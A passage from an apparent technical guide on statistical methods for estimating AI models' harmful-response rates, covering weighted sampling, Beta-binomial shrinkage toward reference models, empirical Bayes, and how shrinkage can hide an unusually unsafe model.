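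At a true rate of 2%, this design has a standard error of about 0.5 points, half that of 200 random labels. But even if the evaluator finds no failures in the 144 labelled responses that the judge did not flag, the judge could still have missed about 20 failures among all the unflagged responses, nearly as many as it caught. The evaluator can rule out that many missed failures only by labelling more unflagged responses.

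*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. An item's probability of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from an existing safety model. The estimate divides each item's views by that probability, so a change in the risk model should mainly affect the width of the interval. In three policy areas, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8.

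The increase in precision is smaller than those factors suggest, because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. The system shows that weighted sampling finds rare violations at scale, but it still depends on a judge, because a language model does most of the labelling. People check the model's labels on separate samples. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan-Gladen correction as an option but prefer to monitor the judge's error rates. They report that in many policy areas, inconsistent labelling and changes in the mix of content cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does.

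Weighted sampling also depends on the quality of the score that guides it. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) directs human labels to the items about which a model is least certain, and reports needing over 80% fewer labels than classical methods in some experiments. However, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) finds that when those uncertainty scores are poor, the estimates can become very noisy and the intervals wide. If the score rates a failure as almost certainly safe, that failure has a tiny chance of being selected, and an enormous weight if it is. Giving every response a reasonable minimum chance of selection limits the weights, but means that people label more responses that turn out to be harmless.

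## Shrinking a noisy rate toward a reference population

Suppose 20 models all have a true failure rate of exactly 5%, and an evaluator sends each one 40 harmful requests. In 95% of such tests, at least one model gives four or more harmful responses, and in 94% at least one gives none. The published failure rates would usually range from 0% to 10% or higher. Readers would take the models at the two ends for the safest and the most dangerous, although their results differ only by chance.

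Models' observed failure rates differ partly because the models themselves differ and partly because of luck. Models with the highest observed rates have probably been unlucky as well as bad, and the reverse is true for those with the lowest. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each observed rate toward the average for a group of models, called the reference population.

### A weighted average of two rates

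Suppose the true failure rates of the models in the reference population follow a Beta distribution with mean m and parameters κm and κ(1 − m), where κ is the prior weight. The variance of the true rates is m(1 − m)/(κ + 1), so a large κ means that the models have similar true failure rates.

Now a further model gives k failures in n responses. The Beta update turns the prior into the posterior Beta(κm + k, κ(1 − m) + n − k). Its mean is the shrunken rate:

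(κm + k) / (κ + n) = [κ/(κ + n)] · m + [n/(κ + n)] · (k/n)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the group's rate and the model's own observed rate. If κ equals n, the two get equal weight.

Take an invented reference population with a mean of 5% and a κ of 40, which gives a Beta(2, 38) prior. The true rates in it have a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. For the invented Model A and three other invented results, the formula gives:

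| Result | Observed rate | Weight on the group average | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 10 | 10% | 80% | 6.0% |
| 4 failures in 40 (Model A) | 10% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 40 failures in 400 | 10% | 9% | 9.5% |
| 0 failures in 40 | 0% | 50% | 2.5% |

Shrinking failure rates toward a common average can change the order of the models, but only if they answered different numbers of prompts. For example, a model with 36 failures in 400 prompts has a lower observed rate (9%) than a model with 1 failure in 10 (10%), but a higher shrunken rate (8.6% versus 6.0%).

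Model A's posterior is Beta(6, 74), which gives a 95% credible interval of 2.8% to 14.2%. Without the reference population, the uniform prior gave 4.1% to 23.1%, so shrinkage made the interval 40% shorter, mostly by lowering its upper end. As with the Beta(1, 19) prior, Model A now passes the invented 20% release limit, this time because we assumed it belongs to a population in which only about one model in 560 has a true failure rate above 20%.

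Such assumptions matter more when κ is larger. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to predict how AI systems will do on new benchmarks, but fix κ at 2. They point out that an error in m shifts the estimate by κ/(κ + n) times that error. After 31 observed outcomes, 6.1% of the error remains with κ = 2, whereas 56% would remain with κ = 40.

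### Estimating m and κ from the other models

The evaluator rarely knows m and κ in advance and has to estimate them from the reference models' own counts. Suppose 20 invented reference models each received 40 harmful requests, with these results:

| Failures in 40 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

There are 40 failures in 800 responses, so m is 5%. The observed rates have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, but that figure includes sampling noise and overstates how much the models really differ. If τ² is the variance of the true rates, the variance of the observed rates is on average

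s² = τ² + [m(1 − m) − τ²]/n

where the second term is the noise from having only n responses per model. Solving for τ² subtracts the noise, and the variance formula for the Beta distribution then gives κ:

τ² = [n · s² − m(1 − m)] / (n − 1), and κ = m(1 − m)/τ² − 1

Here s² is 0.00230 and τ² is 0.00114, so the true rates have an estimated standard deviation of 3.4 points and κ is 40.5. This estimation method, the method of moments, chooses the parameters that reproduce the observed mean and variance. An evaluator who didn't subtract the noise would treat the whole observed standard deviation of 4.8 points as real differences and get a κ of about 20. Model A's shrunken rate would then be 8.4% instead of 7.5%.

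Sometimes the observed rates vary less than sampling noise alone would predict, and the estimate of τ² is negative. The usual remedy is to replace the negative estimate with zero, as *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* (Morris, 1983) does in a closely related formula. That makes κ infinite and sets every model's estimated rate to the group average. With about five reference models and 40 prompts each, this will happen quite often even when the models differ, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence that they are all alike.

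The marginal likelihood makes fuller use of the counts. For given m and κ, the probability that a model drawn from the population gives k failures in n responses is

P(k) = C(n, k) · B(κm + k, κ(1 − m) + n − k) / B(κm, κ(1 − m))

where B is the beta function, which scales a Beta curve so that its area is one. Software multiplies these probabilities across the reference models and searches for the m and κ that make the product largest. For the invented counts it finds 5.0% and about 41, almost the same as the moments. Its advantage is that n can differ from model to model. The moment method can also cope with unequal tests if the evaluator subtracts each group's own noise before averaging, as Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) do in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, which applies shrinkage to language models' accuracy on small topics.

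Both methods assume that each model's sampling noise is independent of the others'. Most benchmarks send the same prompts to every model, so an unusually hard set raises all the observed rates together. That shifts m but adds little to the spread between models. The binomial formula still includes this shared variation in each model's noise, so subtracting the full binomial variance from the observed spread makes τ² too small and κ too large. Mixed models with a term for each prompt, like those NIST uses, avoid the problem if the evaluator has per-prompt results.

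The counts must also come from the same kind of prompts and an equally accurate judge. Selection into the reference population can distort both m and κ.

### Uncertainty about κ

Twenty reference models determine m fairly well. Its standard error is 1.1 points, and an error of that size would move Model A's shrunken rate by about half a point. They determine κ poorly. By the usual likelihood calculation, the 95% interval for κ in the invented population runs from roughly 11 to 600. Keeping m at 5%, the results for Model A across that range are:

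| κ | Shrunken rate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.9% | 3% to 18% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 3% to 14% |
| 600 | 5.3% | 4% to 7% |

Credible intervals that treat a single estimate of κ as known are too narrow. For example, an evaluator whose estimate happened to be 600 would report an interval only 3 or 4 points wide for a model tested on 40 prompts. Ergun and colleagues acknowledge that their posterior doesn't fully represent the uncertainty in its estimated prior.

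*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, gives a simple correction for estimates with normal errors. If N other cases supplied the amount of shrinkage, add

[2/(N − 2)] · (distance that shrinkage moved the estimate)²

to the posterior variance. This can serve as a rough guide for counts. Model A moved 2.5 points, so with 20 reference models its interval should be about 4% wider, and with five reference models about 22% wider. The correction is larger for extreme results. An invented model with 12 failures in 40 moves 12.5 points, from 30% to 17.5%, and needs an interval about 40% wider even with 20 reference models.

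Another solution is to give m and κ prior distributions and average over their plausible values. A case study for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, does this for counts of successes and failures. It uses a uniform prior for m and, for values of κ above 1, a prior proportional to κ^(−2.5). The resulting intervals include the uncertainty about both parameters, but with few reference models they depend strongly on the prior for κ. In the invented population, the 20 counts are 1.8 times as probable with a κ of 40 as with a κ of 20, but the Stan prior makes 20 about 5.7 times as plausible as 40 beforehand. Using this prior would therefore lead to less shrinkage than the counts alone support. In a safety evaluation, too little shrinkage is the more cautious error for a model with a high observed rate, but the less cautious one for a model with no failures, because its estimate stays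 closer to zero.

Allowing for this uncertainty doesn't cancel the gain in precision. In an application described in *Interval estimation for empirical bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator*, Morris (1977) obtained intervals that were 37% shorter than the ordinary ones and still contained the true values more often than their stated level required.

### Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein result

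Estimating a prior from other cases is called empirical Bayes, a name introduced by the statistician Herbert Robbins. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), Robbins considered an estimation problem that recurs many times, each time with a new unknown quantity drawn from the same unknown distribution. If the statistician knew that distribution, Bayes' rule would give the estimate with the smallest average squared error. Robbins showed that the observed data from the other cases can often be used in place of the distribution.

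His solution for success-or-failure data doesn't assume a Beta distribution or any other shape. Applied to models with 40 responses each, it sets aside the last response and estimates the failure rate of a model with k failures in the first 39 as

[(k + 1)/40] · (number of models with k + 1 failures in 40) / (number of models with k failures in the first 39)

This formula approaches the best possible estimate from 39 responses when there are thousands of reference models, but it is useless with 20. For example, none of the invented reference models has exactly six failures, so the formula would assign a failure rate of 0% to a model with five failures in 39. Morris distinguishes this approach from parametric empirical Bayes, which assumes a family of curves such as the Beta and estimates only its mean and spread. Evaluators with a few dozen reference models need the parametric approach.

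Charles Stein arrived at shrinkage without assuming any population. Suppose a statistician measures each of several quantities once, with independent normal errors of the same known variance. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. In *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), James and Stein gave a formula that has a lower expected total squared error than the measurements whenever there are at least three quantities, whatever their true values are. The quantities can be unrelated. The formula pulls every measurement toward a fixed point. If all the true values lie at that point, the expected total squared error is 2 times the error variance, compared with N times the error variance for N separate measurements. The advantage shrinks as the true values move away from the point.

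A version for four or more quantities shrinks toward their own average z̄:

estimate = z̄ + [1 − (N − 3)σ²/S] · (z − z̄), with S = Σ(z − z̄)²

Here z is one measurement and σ² is the variance of its error. The term (N − 3)σ²/S estimates the share of the observed variance that is noise, so this formula makes the same subtraction as the moment method for κ.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested it on baseball. They took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and tried to predict the share of at-bats in which each player would get a hit during the rest of the season. The average across players was 26.5%. The estimated noise share was 0.791, so each player's early result kept only 21% of its distance from the average. In the Beta-binomial formula, that would correspond to a κ of about 170 at-bats.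 The results for the two highest and two lowest early averages were:

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 40.0% | 29.0% | 34.6% |
| F. Robinson | 37.8% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
| Munson | 17.8% | 24.4% | 31.6% |
| Alvis | 15.6% | 23.9% | 20.0% |

The total squared error was 17.56 for the early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates, on a scale where each early average has a standard error of about one. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. This is a single dataset, but Efron and Morris say they considered no examples other than those in their paper. They deliberately included Clemente, a known exceptional hitter, to make the test harder for shrinkage.

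The James–Stein formula requires equal sample sizes, and the players all had 45 at-bats. In a second example, Efron and Morris used a generalisation for unequal samples to estimate how common toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, was in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above what its age mix predicted, but the standard error was 30 points, and its estimate fell to 3.5% above. The next city, at 21% above with a standard error of only 3.9 points, fell only to 19% and became the highest. Rankings can reverse in the same way when AI evaluations combine small and large test sets.

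### What shrinkage guarantees

The James–Stein theorem doesn't fully carry over to failure counts. Forty responses can produce only 41 different counts, and Gutmann (1982), in *Stein's Paradox is Impossible in Problems with Finite Sample Space*, proved that when the number of possible results is finite, no shrinkage rule beats the raw rates for every set of true failure rates. If every model's true rate were zero, for example, every raw rate would be exactly right, but the Beta(2, 38) prior would give each model an estimate of 2.5% after 40 responses. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* nevertheless describes the benefit of shrinkage as quite insensitive to the exact probability model, and the baseball data, which are also counts, support that.

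For counts, the formula is guaranteed to reduce squared error on average over a population. If models come from a population with mean m and the spread that κ implies, the formula multiplies the expected squared error by n/(κ + n). For the invented population and 40 prompts per model, the expected squared error halves, and the typical error falls from 3.4 to 2.4 percentage points. A theorem from Morris implies that the true rates needn't follow a Beta curve, because any population with the same mean and variance gives the same average squared error. The theorem doesn't cover the intervals, whose coverage depends on the shape of the curve. It also treats m and κ as known, so it holds only approximately when the evaluator estimates them, and the approximation is worse with fewer reference models.

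This guarantee applies to the total error, not to each member's error. With the Beta(2, 38) prior and 40 prompts, shrinkage lowers the expected squared error for a model whose true failure rate is between 1.6% and 14.7%, and raises it for a model outside that range. About 86% of the invented population is within the range, so an evaluator who knows only that Model A is a random member of the population can expect shrinkage to help. The evaluator can no longer expect this if there is a separate reason to think Model A is unusual, such as a training method that none of the reference models share.

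Shrinkage can make the estimate for a single member much worse. Efron and Morris show that with the James–Stein formula, one member's expected squared error in a group of N can reach about N/4 times that of its plain measurement, or about 4.5 times with 18 members, even though the group's total expected squared error falls. In the baseball data, the shrunken estimate was worse for Clemente, the best hitter in the group. The equivalent in a safety evaluation is an unusually dangerous model, and a sum of squared errors gives no extra weight to the error on that model.

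Efron and Morris offer a compromise that limits how far shrinkage can move any one estimate. With a cap of 0.68 standard errors, Clemente's estimate became 35.1%, close to his eventual 34.6%. The total error rose from 5.0 to about 5.8, still a third of the raw averages' total. The cap also worsened the estimate for Munson, whose low average was due to bad luck rather than weak hitting. For the invented Model A, the same cap would be 3.2 points. Shrinkage moves Model A's estimate by only 2.5 points, so it would stay at 7.5%.

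## Checking whether shrinkage helped or hid a bad model

In the invented reference population, with a mean of 5% and a κ of 40, shrinkage halves the average squared error of estimates from 40 prompts. But it can make the estimates worse for the few models far from the average, which are the ones evaluators worry about most.

### The error at different true rates

For a model with true rate p, the mean squared error of the shrunken rate has two parts:

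[n/(κ + n)]² · p(1 − p)/n + [κ/(κ + n)]² · (p − m)²

The first part is sampling noise, which shrinkage reduces. The second is the squared bias from pulling the estimate toward the group mean m. For this population and 40 prompts, the results are as follows, where the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error:

| True rate | Average shrunken rate | Typical error, observed rate | Typical error, shrunken rate | Change in squared error |
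|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 1.6 points | 2.1 points | × 1.87 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 3.4 points | 1.7 points | × 0.25 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 4.7 points | 3.4 points | × 0.53 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 6.3 points | 8.1 points | × 1.66 |
| 30% | 17.5% | 7.2 points | 13.0 points | × 3.23 |

For a model at the group average, shrinkage cuts the squared error to a quarter. For a model that fails 20% of the time, it raises the squared error by about two thirds and reports 12.5% on average. Rearranging the formula shows that shrinkage helps when

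(p − m)² < p(1 − p) · (1/n + 2/κ)

which is where the earlier range of 1.6% to 14.7% comes from. Testing with more prompts doesn't widen this range. With 400 prompts it is slightly narrower, at 1.9% to 12.6%, but the damage outside it is much smaller. A model with a true rate of 20% then gets an average estimate of 18.6%, and its typical error rises only from 2.0 to 2.3 points.

If the population is as described, the shrunken estimate of 12.5% is right for a model with 8 failures in 40. Models that show 8 failures have that true rate on average, because most of them were unlucky. This doesn't contradict the table, which shows the average estimate over the counts that a model with a true rate of 20% might produce. The 12.5% is instead an average over the models that might have produced a count of 8. That is more useful to an evaluator, who sees only the count, but it depends on the population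 being right for the model under test. Only about one model in 64 in the invented population has a true rate above 14.7%. If such models are more common among those like the one under test, 12.5% is too low even as an average over models with 8 failures.

The intervals have the same weakness. For a model with a true rate of 20%, the 95% credible intervals from this population contain 20% in only 56% of tests, compared with 93% for Wilson intervals. Almost all of the credible intervals that miss lie entirely below the true rate.

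### Unequal costs of error

Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of models that answered the same number of prompts. But a safety decision usually compares a rate with a fixed limit, and shrinkage can move a model's estimated rate across that limit.

Suppose an evaluator investigates any model whose estimated failure rate is at least 10%. With 40 prompts, the observed rate reaches that threshold at four failures, but the shrunken rate doesn't reach it until six.

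| Rule | Models at 5% wrongly investigated | Models at 20% missed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate at least 10% | 13.8% | 2.8% |
| Shrunken rate at least 10% | 1.4% | 16.1% |

Shrinkage removes nine in ten of the false alarms on typical models but misses nearly six times as many dangerous models. A false alarm means another round of testing for the developer and perhaps some delay, while a miss could lead to the release of a model that gives harmful answers to one in five harmful requests. Squared error counts an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally, so a lower average squared error doesn't show that the trade-off was worthwhile.

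The choice of penalty can also change which method looks best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses an adjustable penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, its new estimator usually beat the strongest earlier one. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, the earlier method could win because it tended to overestimate. Reporting the best estimate still gives the best expected score, so the unequal penalties don't justify inflating a published rate. The evaluator can account for the unequal consequences of the two errors when deciding how to act on the estimate.

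### Four ways to protect against hiding an outlier

The simplest protection is to publish both the observed and shrunken estimates. For the invented Model A, this would be "4 of 40, observed rate 10%, 95% interval 4.0% to 23.1%; shrunken rate 7.5%, 95% interval 2.8% to 14.2%, from 20 reference models". Readers can then see how much the reference models lowered the estimated rate and narrowed the interval. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by combining pooling with imprecise probability, which uses a set of priors instead of one and reports the range of resulting estimates. It also limits pooling to subdomains within the same domain, which share a prior.

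Another protection is to shrink toward a more suitable average. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 1,535 of seven models' 41,944 responses were harmful (3.7%). The three models from Google's Gemma family averaged 5.55%, so the other four must have averaged about 2.2%. If an evaluator weighted a Gemma model's own rate and the group average equally, as in the invented example, shrinking toward the other four models instead of the Gemma family would lower the reported rate by about 1.7 percentage points.

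The pattern of failures also differed by family. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 prompts. All seven models did so on 18 of these, and all three Gemma models, but no others, did so on 43. Related models share weaknesses, so they are a better guide to each other. But three related models provide less evidence of how much models vary than three unrelated ones would, and a family of three is far too small to estimate κ. A model developed differently from the rest of its family could also be an outlier within it.

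The evaluator can avoid choosing one narrow group by using regression to predict each model's rate from features such as its family, size and training method, then shrinking toward that prediction instead of a common average. This works only if the features predict the behaviour, and obvious ones may not. In the seven-model study, model size did not consistently predict the harmful response rate, and the largest Gemma model had the highest rate in its family.

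A heavier-tailed prior allows for models that don't resemble the group at all. Suppose the evaluator believes that 95% of models come from the invented population and that the other 5% could have any failure rate, with all values equally likely. The posterior then also updates the probability that the model belongs to the unusual 5%:

| Failures in 40 | Observed rate | Shrunken rate, original prior | Shrunken rate, heavier-tailed prior |
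|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Model A) | 10% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 20% | 12.5% | 13.7% |
| 12 | 30% | 17.5% | 27.3% |

The heavier tail works well for 12 failures in 40 prompts, a result so unlikely under the original population that the evaluator mostly stops relying on that population. It makes little difference for 8 failures, the average count for a model with a true rate of 20%. With only 40 prompts, the evaluator can't reliably distinguish such a model from a typical one that was unlucky, so the heavier tail protects only against extreme results.

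The evaluator can also decide on the probability that the failure rate exceeds a limit, rather than on the estimate itself. If missing a dangerous model costs C times as much as a false alarm, investigation has the lower expected cost when

probability that the rate exceeds the limit > 1/(1 + C)

With C = 9, the rule is to investigate whenever the probability that the true rate exceeds the limit is above 10%. If the limit is also 10%, this probability is 18.6% for Model A, so the evaluator investigates even though the shrunken rate of 7.5% is below the limit. For a model with three failures, the probability is 9.4%, so it passes. The rule therefore restores the cutoff of four failures and misses only 2.8% of models with a true rate of 20%.

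This is the best of the four protections for a release decision, because it states the losses explicitly and uses the whole posterior. But the probability of exceeding a high limit depends heavily on the tail of the prior. The probability that Model A's rate exceeds 20% is 0.06% with the original population, 0.2% with the heavier-tailed prior and 6.6% with a uniform prior. Forty responses are too few to determine which prior is right. If the choice of prior changes the decision, the evaluator needs more prompts for that model.

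### Two tests on real evaluation data

Fogliato and colleagues gave the early evidence that shrinkage improves language-model evaluations. They compared three methods for estimating the accuracy of four open-weight models on topics within larger question sets. The direct method uses the observed accuracy on each topic. The regression method predicts that accuracy from the question text, the model's confidence, and which model and task are involved. The empirical Bayes method shrinks the observed accuracy toward the regression prediction, and shrinks it more when the observed accuracy is noisy or the regression fits well.

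They repeatedly drew small samples from each dataset, 1,000 times in all, and used accuracy on the full dataset as the truth. Across the multiple-choice datasets, empirical Bayes had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the direct method and 20% lower than regression alone. When they gave every topic the same number of questions, the median ratios to the direct method's error were:

| Questions per topic | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
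|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The regression's bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so by 50 questions its estimates were much worse than simple counting. Empirical Bayes avoided this by giving more weight to the observed accuracy. But on the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, its error was 1.6 times that of simple counting. Most of the topics there were large, so simple counting was already precise.

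These results support shrinkage for a table of many topic scores. They are weaker evidence about whether shrinkage hides a dangerous model, because the main measure averages the error over all topics and can mask a large error on one bad topic. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise against minimising average error when only some of the estimates matter. Their intervals are about 20% narrower than the direct ones, but correct coverage is guaranteed only on average across topics. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) likewise describes empirical Bayes as well suited to a combined error over many quantities, but an evaluator deciding whether to release one model has a different aim.

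Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* describes a more recent test, in which a program must predict whether an AI system will answer unseen benchmark questions correctly after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of that system's results on the same benchmark. The organisers keep the test benchmarks separate from the training data and randomly split each benchmark's questions into those that can be revealed and those used for scoring. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, combined over the six result counts with half weight for the first and last. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

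The entry by Ergun and colleagues uses the Beta update with a fixed κ of 2. Its prior mean comes from the same system's record on other benchmarks when there is enough data, and otherwise from an average over all systems and benchmarks. They tested variations on 79 public pairs of system and benchmark, averaging over eight random splits:

| Prior mean | κ | Score over all budgets | Score after 31 results |
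|---|---|---|---|
| From past results | 0.5 | 0.2082 | 0.1744 |
| From past results | 2 | 0.2003 | 0.1742 |
| From past results | 8 | 0.2094 | 0.1759 |
| From past results | 32 | 0.2288 | 0.1919 |
| 50% for every pair | 2 | 0.1996 | 0.1742 |

A prior based on past results did no better than starting every pair at 50%, which is the uniform prior when κ is 2. Before any results were revealed, the prior from past results scored 0.2531, slightly worse than always predicting 50%. Giving it a weight of 32 made the predictions considerably worse, and they were still worse after 31 results.

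The comparison of prior means is weaker than it looks because it mainly concerns 33 of the 79 pairs. For the other 46, the program had too little data on the system and used the overall average, about 51%, so the two priors were almost identical. Ergun and colleagues also repeatedly used the 79 pairs during development, and they did not test the coverage of their intervals. The entry's one official run scored 0.1885 but did not compare different priors. The competition accepts entries until 20 November 2026, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*, so the score does not establish a final ranking.

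The right κ depends on how much the true rates vary, so the result for κ doesn't mean that 2 is the right weight for harmful response rates. Around a mean of 50%, a κ of 2 corresponds to a standard deviation of 29 points between true rates, and a κ of 32 to 9 points. The larger weight failed because success rates on different benchmarks vary far more than 9 points. A κ of 40 is reasonable for the invented population because the 20 reference models' counts suggest that their true rates are that similar. If those models had come from another test or another kind of system, their counts wouldn't have supported using 40.

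### Using reference models without pulling the level

Reference models can also show which prompts are difficult, and an evaluator can use this without assuming that the new model fails about as often as they do. Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from a subset of its questions. They put questions on which the reference models had identical results into the same group. When many questions share a group, their estimate is

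average on the sampled questions + Σ (group's share of the benchmark − its share of the sample) · expected score on the group

The sum corrects for a sample that contains too many easy or hard questions. The differences between shares add up to zero, so if the expected scores are off by the same amount in every group, the error cancels. A model that fails 15 points more often than expected on every kind of prompt therefore keeps its high observed rate. The correction goes wrong only if the prompts that are hard for the model differ from those the expected scores mark as hard, as happened with the Gemma models.

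This check matters when a new model lies outside the range of the reference models. Cordero Encinar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that methods using reference models had difficulty beating the average of a plain random sample for such models. Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested models inside and outside the reference range, and they report that several methods can reliably beat the plain average. Their own method needs every reference model's result on every prompt. It estimates a score on a fixed benchmark, so it doesn't remove the uncertainty about new prompts.

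### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, offers a more general tool. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework for fitting Bayesian mixed models, also called multilevel models, to evaluation results. Their first example has one AI model and several domains, such as coding and reasoning:

correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

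log-odds of p_j ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The domains share an average μ and a spread σ, which the software estimates from all the results. This shrinks each domain's estimate toward μ, and a small σ shrinks it more, as a large κ does. Further levels work the same way. In the second example, subdomains vary around their domain, domains around their AI model, and AI models around an overall average. A low score on one reasoning test therefore lowers the estimate for another.

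Estimating the spread together with the rates helps keep shrinkage from hiding an outlier. Suppose an evaluator adds a model with 12 failures in 40 to the 20 invented reference models and recalculates κ by the method of moments. κ falls from 40 to 14 because the models' failure rates now vary more, and the new model's shrunken rate is about 24% instead of 17.5%.

A strong prior on σ can remove this protection. In the two-model example, the prior for the spread between AI models is half-normal with a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds scale. For failure rates around 5%, a σ of 0.1 puts 95% of models between 4.1% and 6.0%, which is equivalent to a κ of about 2,100. The prior did little harm in the published examples, which had hundreds or thousands of results per test. An evaluator who copied it for models with 40 prompts each would report nearly 5% for the invented Model A almost regardless of the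 data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, which would reveal this problem by simulating results from the prior before fitting the data.

The UK AI Security Institute's summary of *HiBayES* says the framework enables reliable evaluation with smaller datasets, and the paper claims robust estimates from fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The paper's low-data example uses the 165 tasks of the agent benchmark GAIA. Four models attempted each task about ten times per setting, and two of them ran at several levels of reasoning effort. Each task therefore has little data, but there are 11,650 results in total and at least 789 for every model. The example shows that pooling can handle many tasks with few results each, which is a different problem from testing one model on 40 prompts. None of the paper's examples compares estimates from small samples with known true rates.

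The GAIA example shows how to check a model's shape. Most tasks had a success rate near 0% or 100%. Luettgau and colleagues compared an ordinary binomial model with a beta-binomial one, which gives each task its own success rate drawn from a Beta distribution. The beta-binomial model scored better on the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data.

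*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used a similar comparison to decide whether to pool. It fitted separate and pooled versions of its statistical models for five laboratory tasks, then chose a pooled version by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well the rest of the data predict each observation. Fitting both versions is good practice, but cross-validation also measures average performance. Pooling can score better because it predicts 19 ordinary AI models well, even if it predicts the dangerous one badly.

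HiBayES also has checks on the computation. The software estimates the posterior from several separate chains of random samples, and the evaluator checks that the chains agree, that they contain enough effectively independent samples, and that few steps failed numerically. These checks show whether the software calculated the posterior correctly for the chosen statistical model, but they can't show whether the tested AI model belongs in the group.

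A posterior predictive check comes closer. It simulates new results from the fitted population and compares them with the observed ones. Luettgau and colleagues mention this check but don't cover it. In the invented population, about one model in 1,100 would fail 12 or more times in 40, so that result is strong evidence that a model doesn't belong. But a model with a true failure rate of 20% reaches 12 failures in only 9% of tests. A threshold of eight failures would catch more such models, but 1.6% of the population would also reach it, so there is a 27% chance that at least one of 20 ordinary models would be flagged. Passing this check is therefore weak evidence that a model is typical.

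### Who belongs in the reference population

All these methods assume exchangeability, which means that before seeing the new model's results, the evaluator knows nothing that sets the model's failure rate apart from those of the reference models. The models can still differ, because the spread of failure rates in the population already allows for that.

Large differences among the reference models do little harm in themselves, because they make shrinkage weak. In *SafeTune* (2026), two small models gave harmful responses to 74.5% and 54.0% of 137 prompts, while two others gave few. If the other two had rates near 5%, κ would be about 1, and shrinkage would barely change a result from 40 prompts. The danger is greater when the reference models are all similarly safe and the new model doesn't resemble them, because their similarity produces a large κ, which pulls the new model's estimate strongly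 toward their average.

The evaluator should choose the reference population before looking at the new model's count, and should not choose its members for their measured safety scores. Several signs suggest that a model doesn't belong:

- Its developer changed something likely to affect the behaviour, for example by fine-tuning it on unusual data or removing safety training that the reference models received.
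- It runs with different filters, tools or instructions. The AIMS competition treats the same model in two different harnesses (the software that runs it and gives it tools) as two separate systems.
- The evaluator is testing it because users or red-teamers, people who deliberately try to provoke failures, have already reported a problem.
- It fails on prompts that none of the reference models failed on. If this were true of all four of the invented Model A's failures, the group average would be a poor guide to them, even though a count of four is unremarkable.
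- Its results on related tests are also far from the group's.
- Its estimate changes substantially when the evaluator removes one reference model or one family, which means that the average or κ depends on a few members.

The evaluator can check the first three signs before testing. If any applies, the evaluator should base the decision on the model's own count and interval, and collect more responses if that interval is too wide.

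## Choosing a comparison baseline and testing the difference

The invented Model A's 4 failures in 40 don't show whether 10% is high or low. To judge that, an evaluator needs a baseline, which may be another model, a group of models, a human result or a fixed threshold. The right one depends on the question:

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Did the new release make the behaviour worse? | The model's predecessor |
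| What did safety training change? | The same model without that training |
| Is the behaviour unusual? | Models from other developers |
| Could the model replace a human expert? | People doing the same tasks |
| Is the rate acceptable? | A threshold fixed before testing |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mainly compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.7. This comparison can reveal a regression, but it may show no difference if both models are equally unsafe.

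The second baseline is harder to obtain because normally only the developer has a version without safety training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open-weight model, gives a partial substitute by comparing stages of training. Reinforcement learning raised the rate at which the safety-trained version refused harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the previous stage, but lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage merged this version with one trained for reasoning and coding, which lowered the refusal rate by 4.4% and raised the compliance rate by 9.9%. The starting point had already received some safety training, so these figures don't measure the full effect of that training.

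A fixed threshold has no sampling error, so the evaluator only needs the interval for the model's rate. Every other baseline in the table is an estimate, and its uncertainty adds to the uncertainty in the model's rate.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

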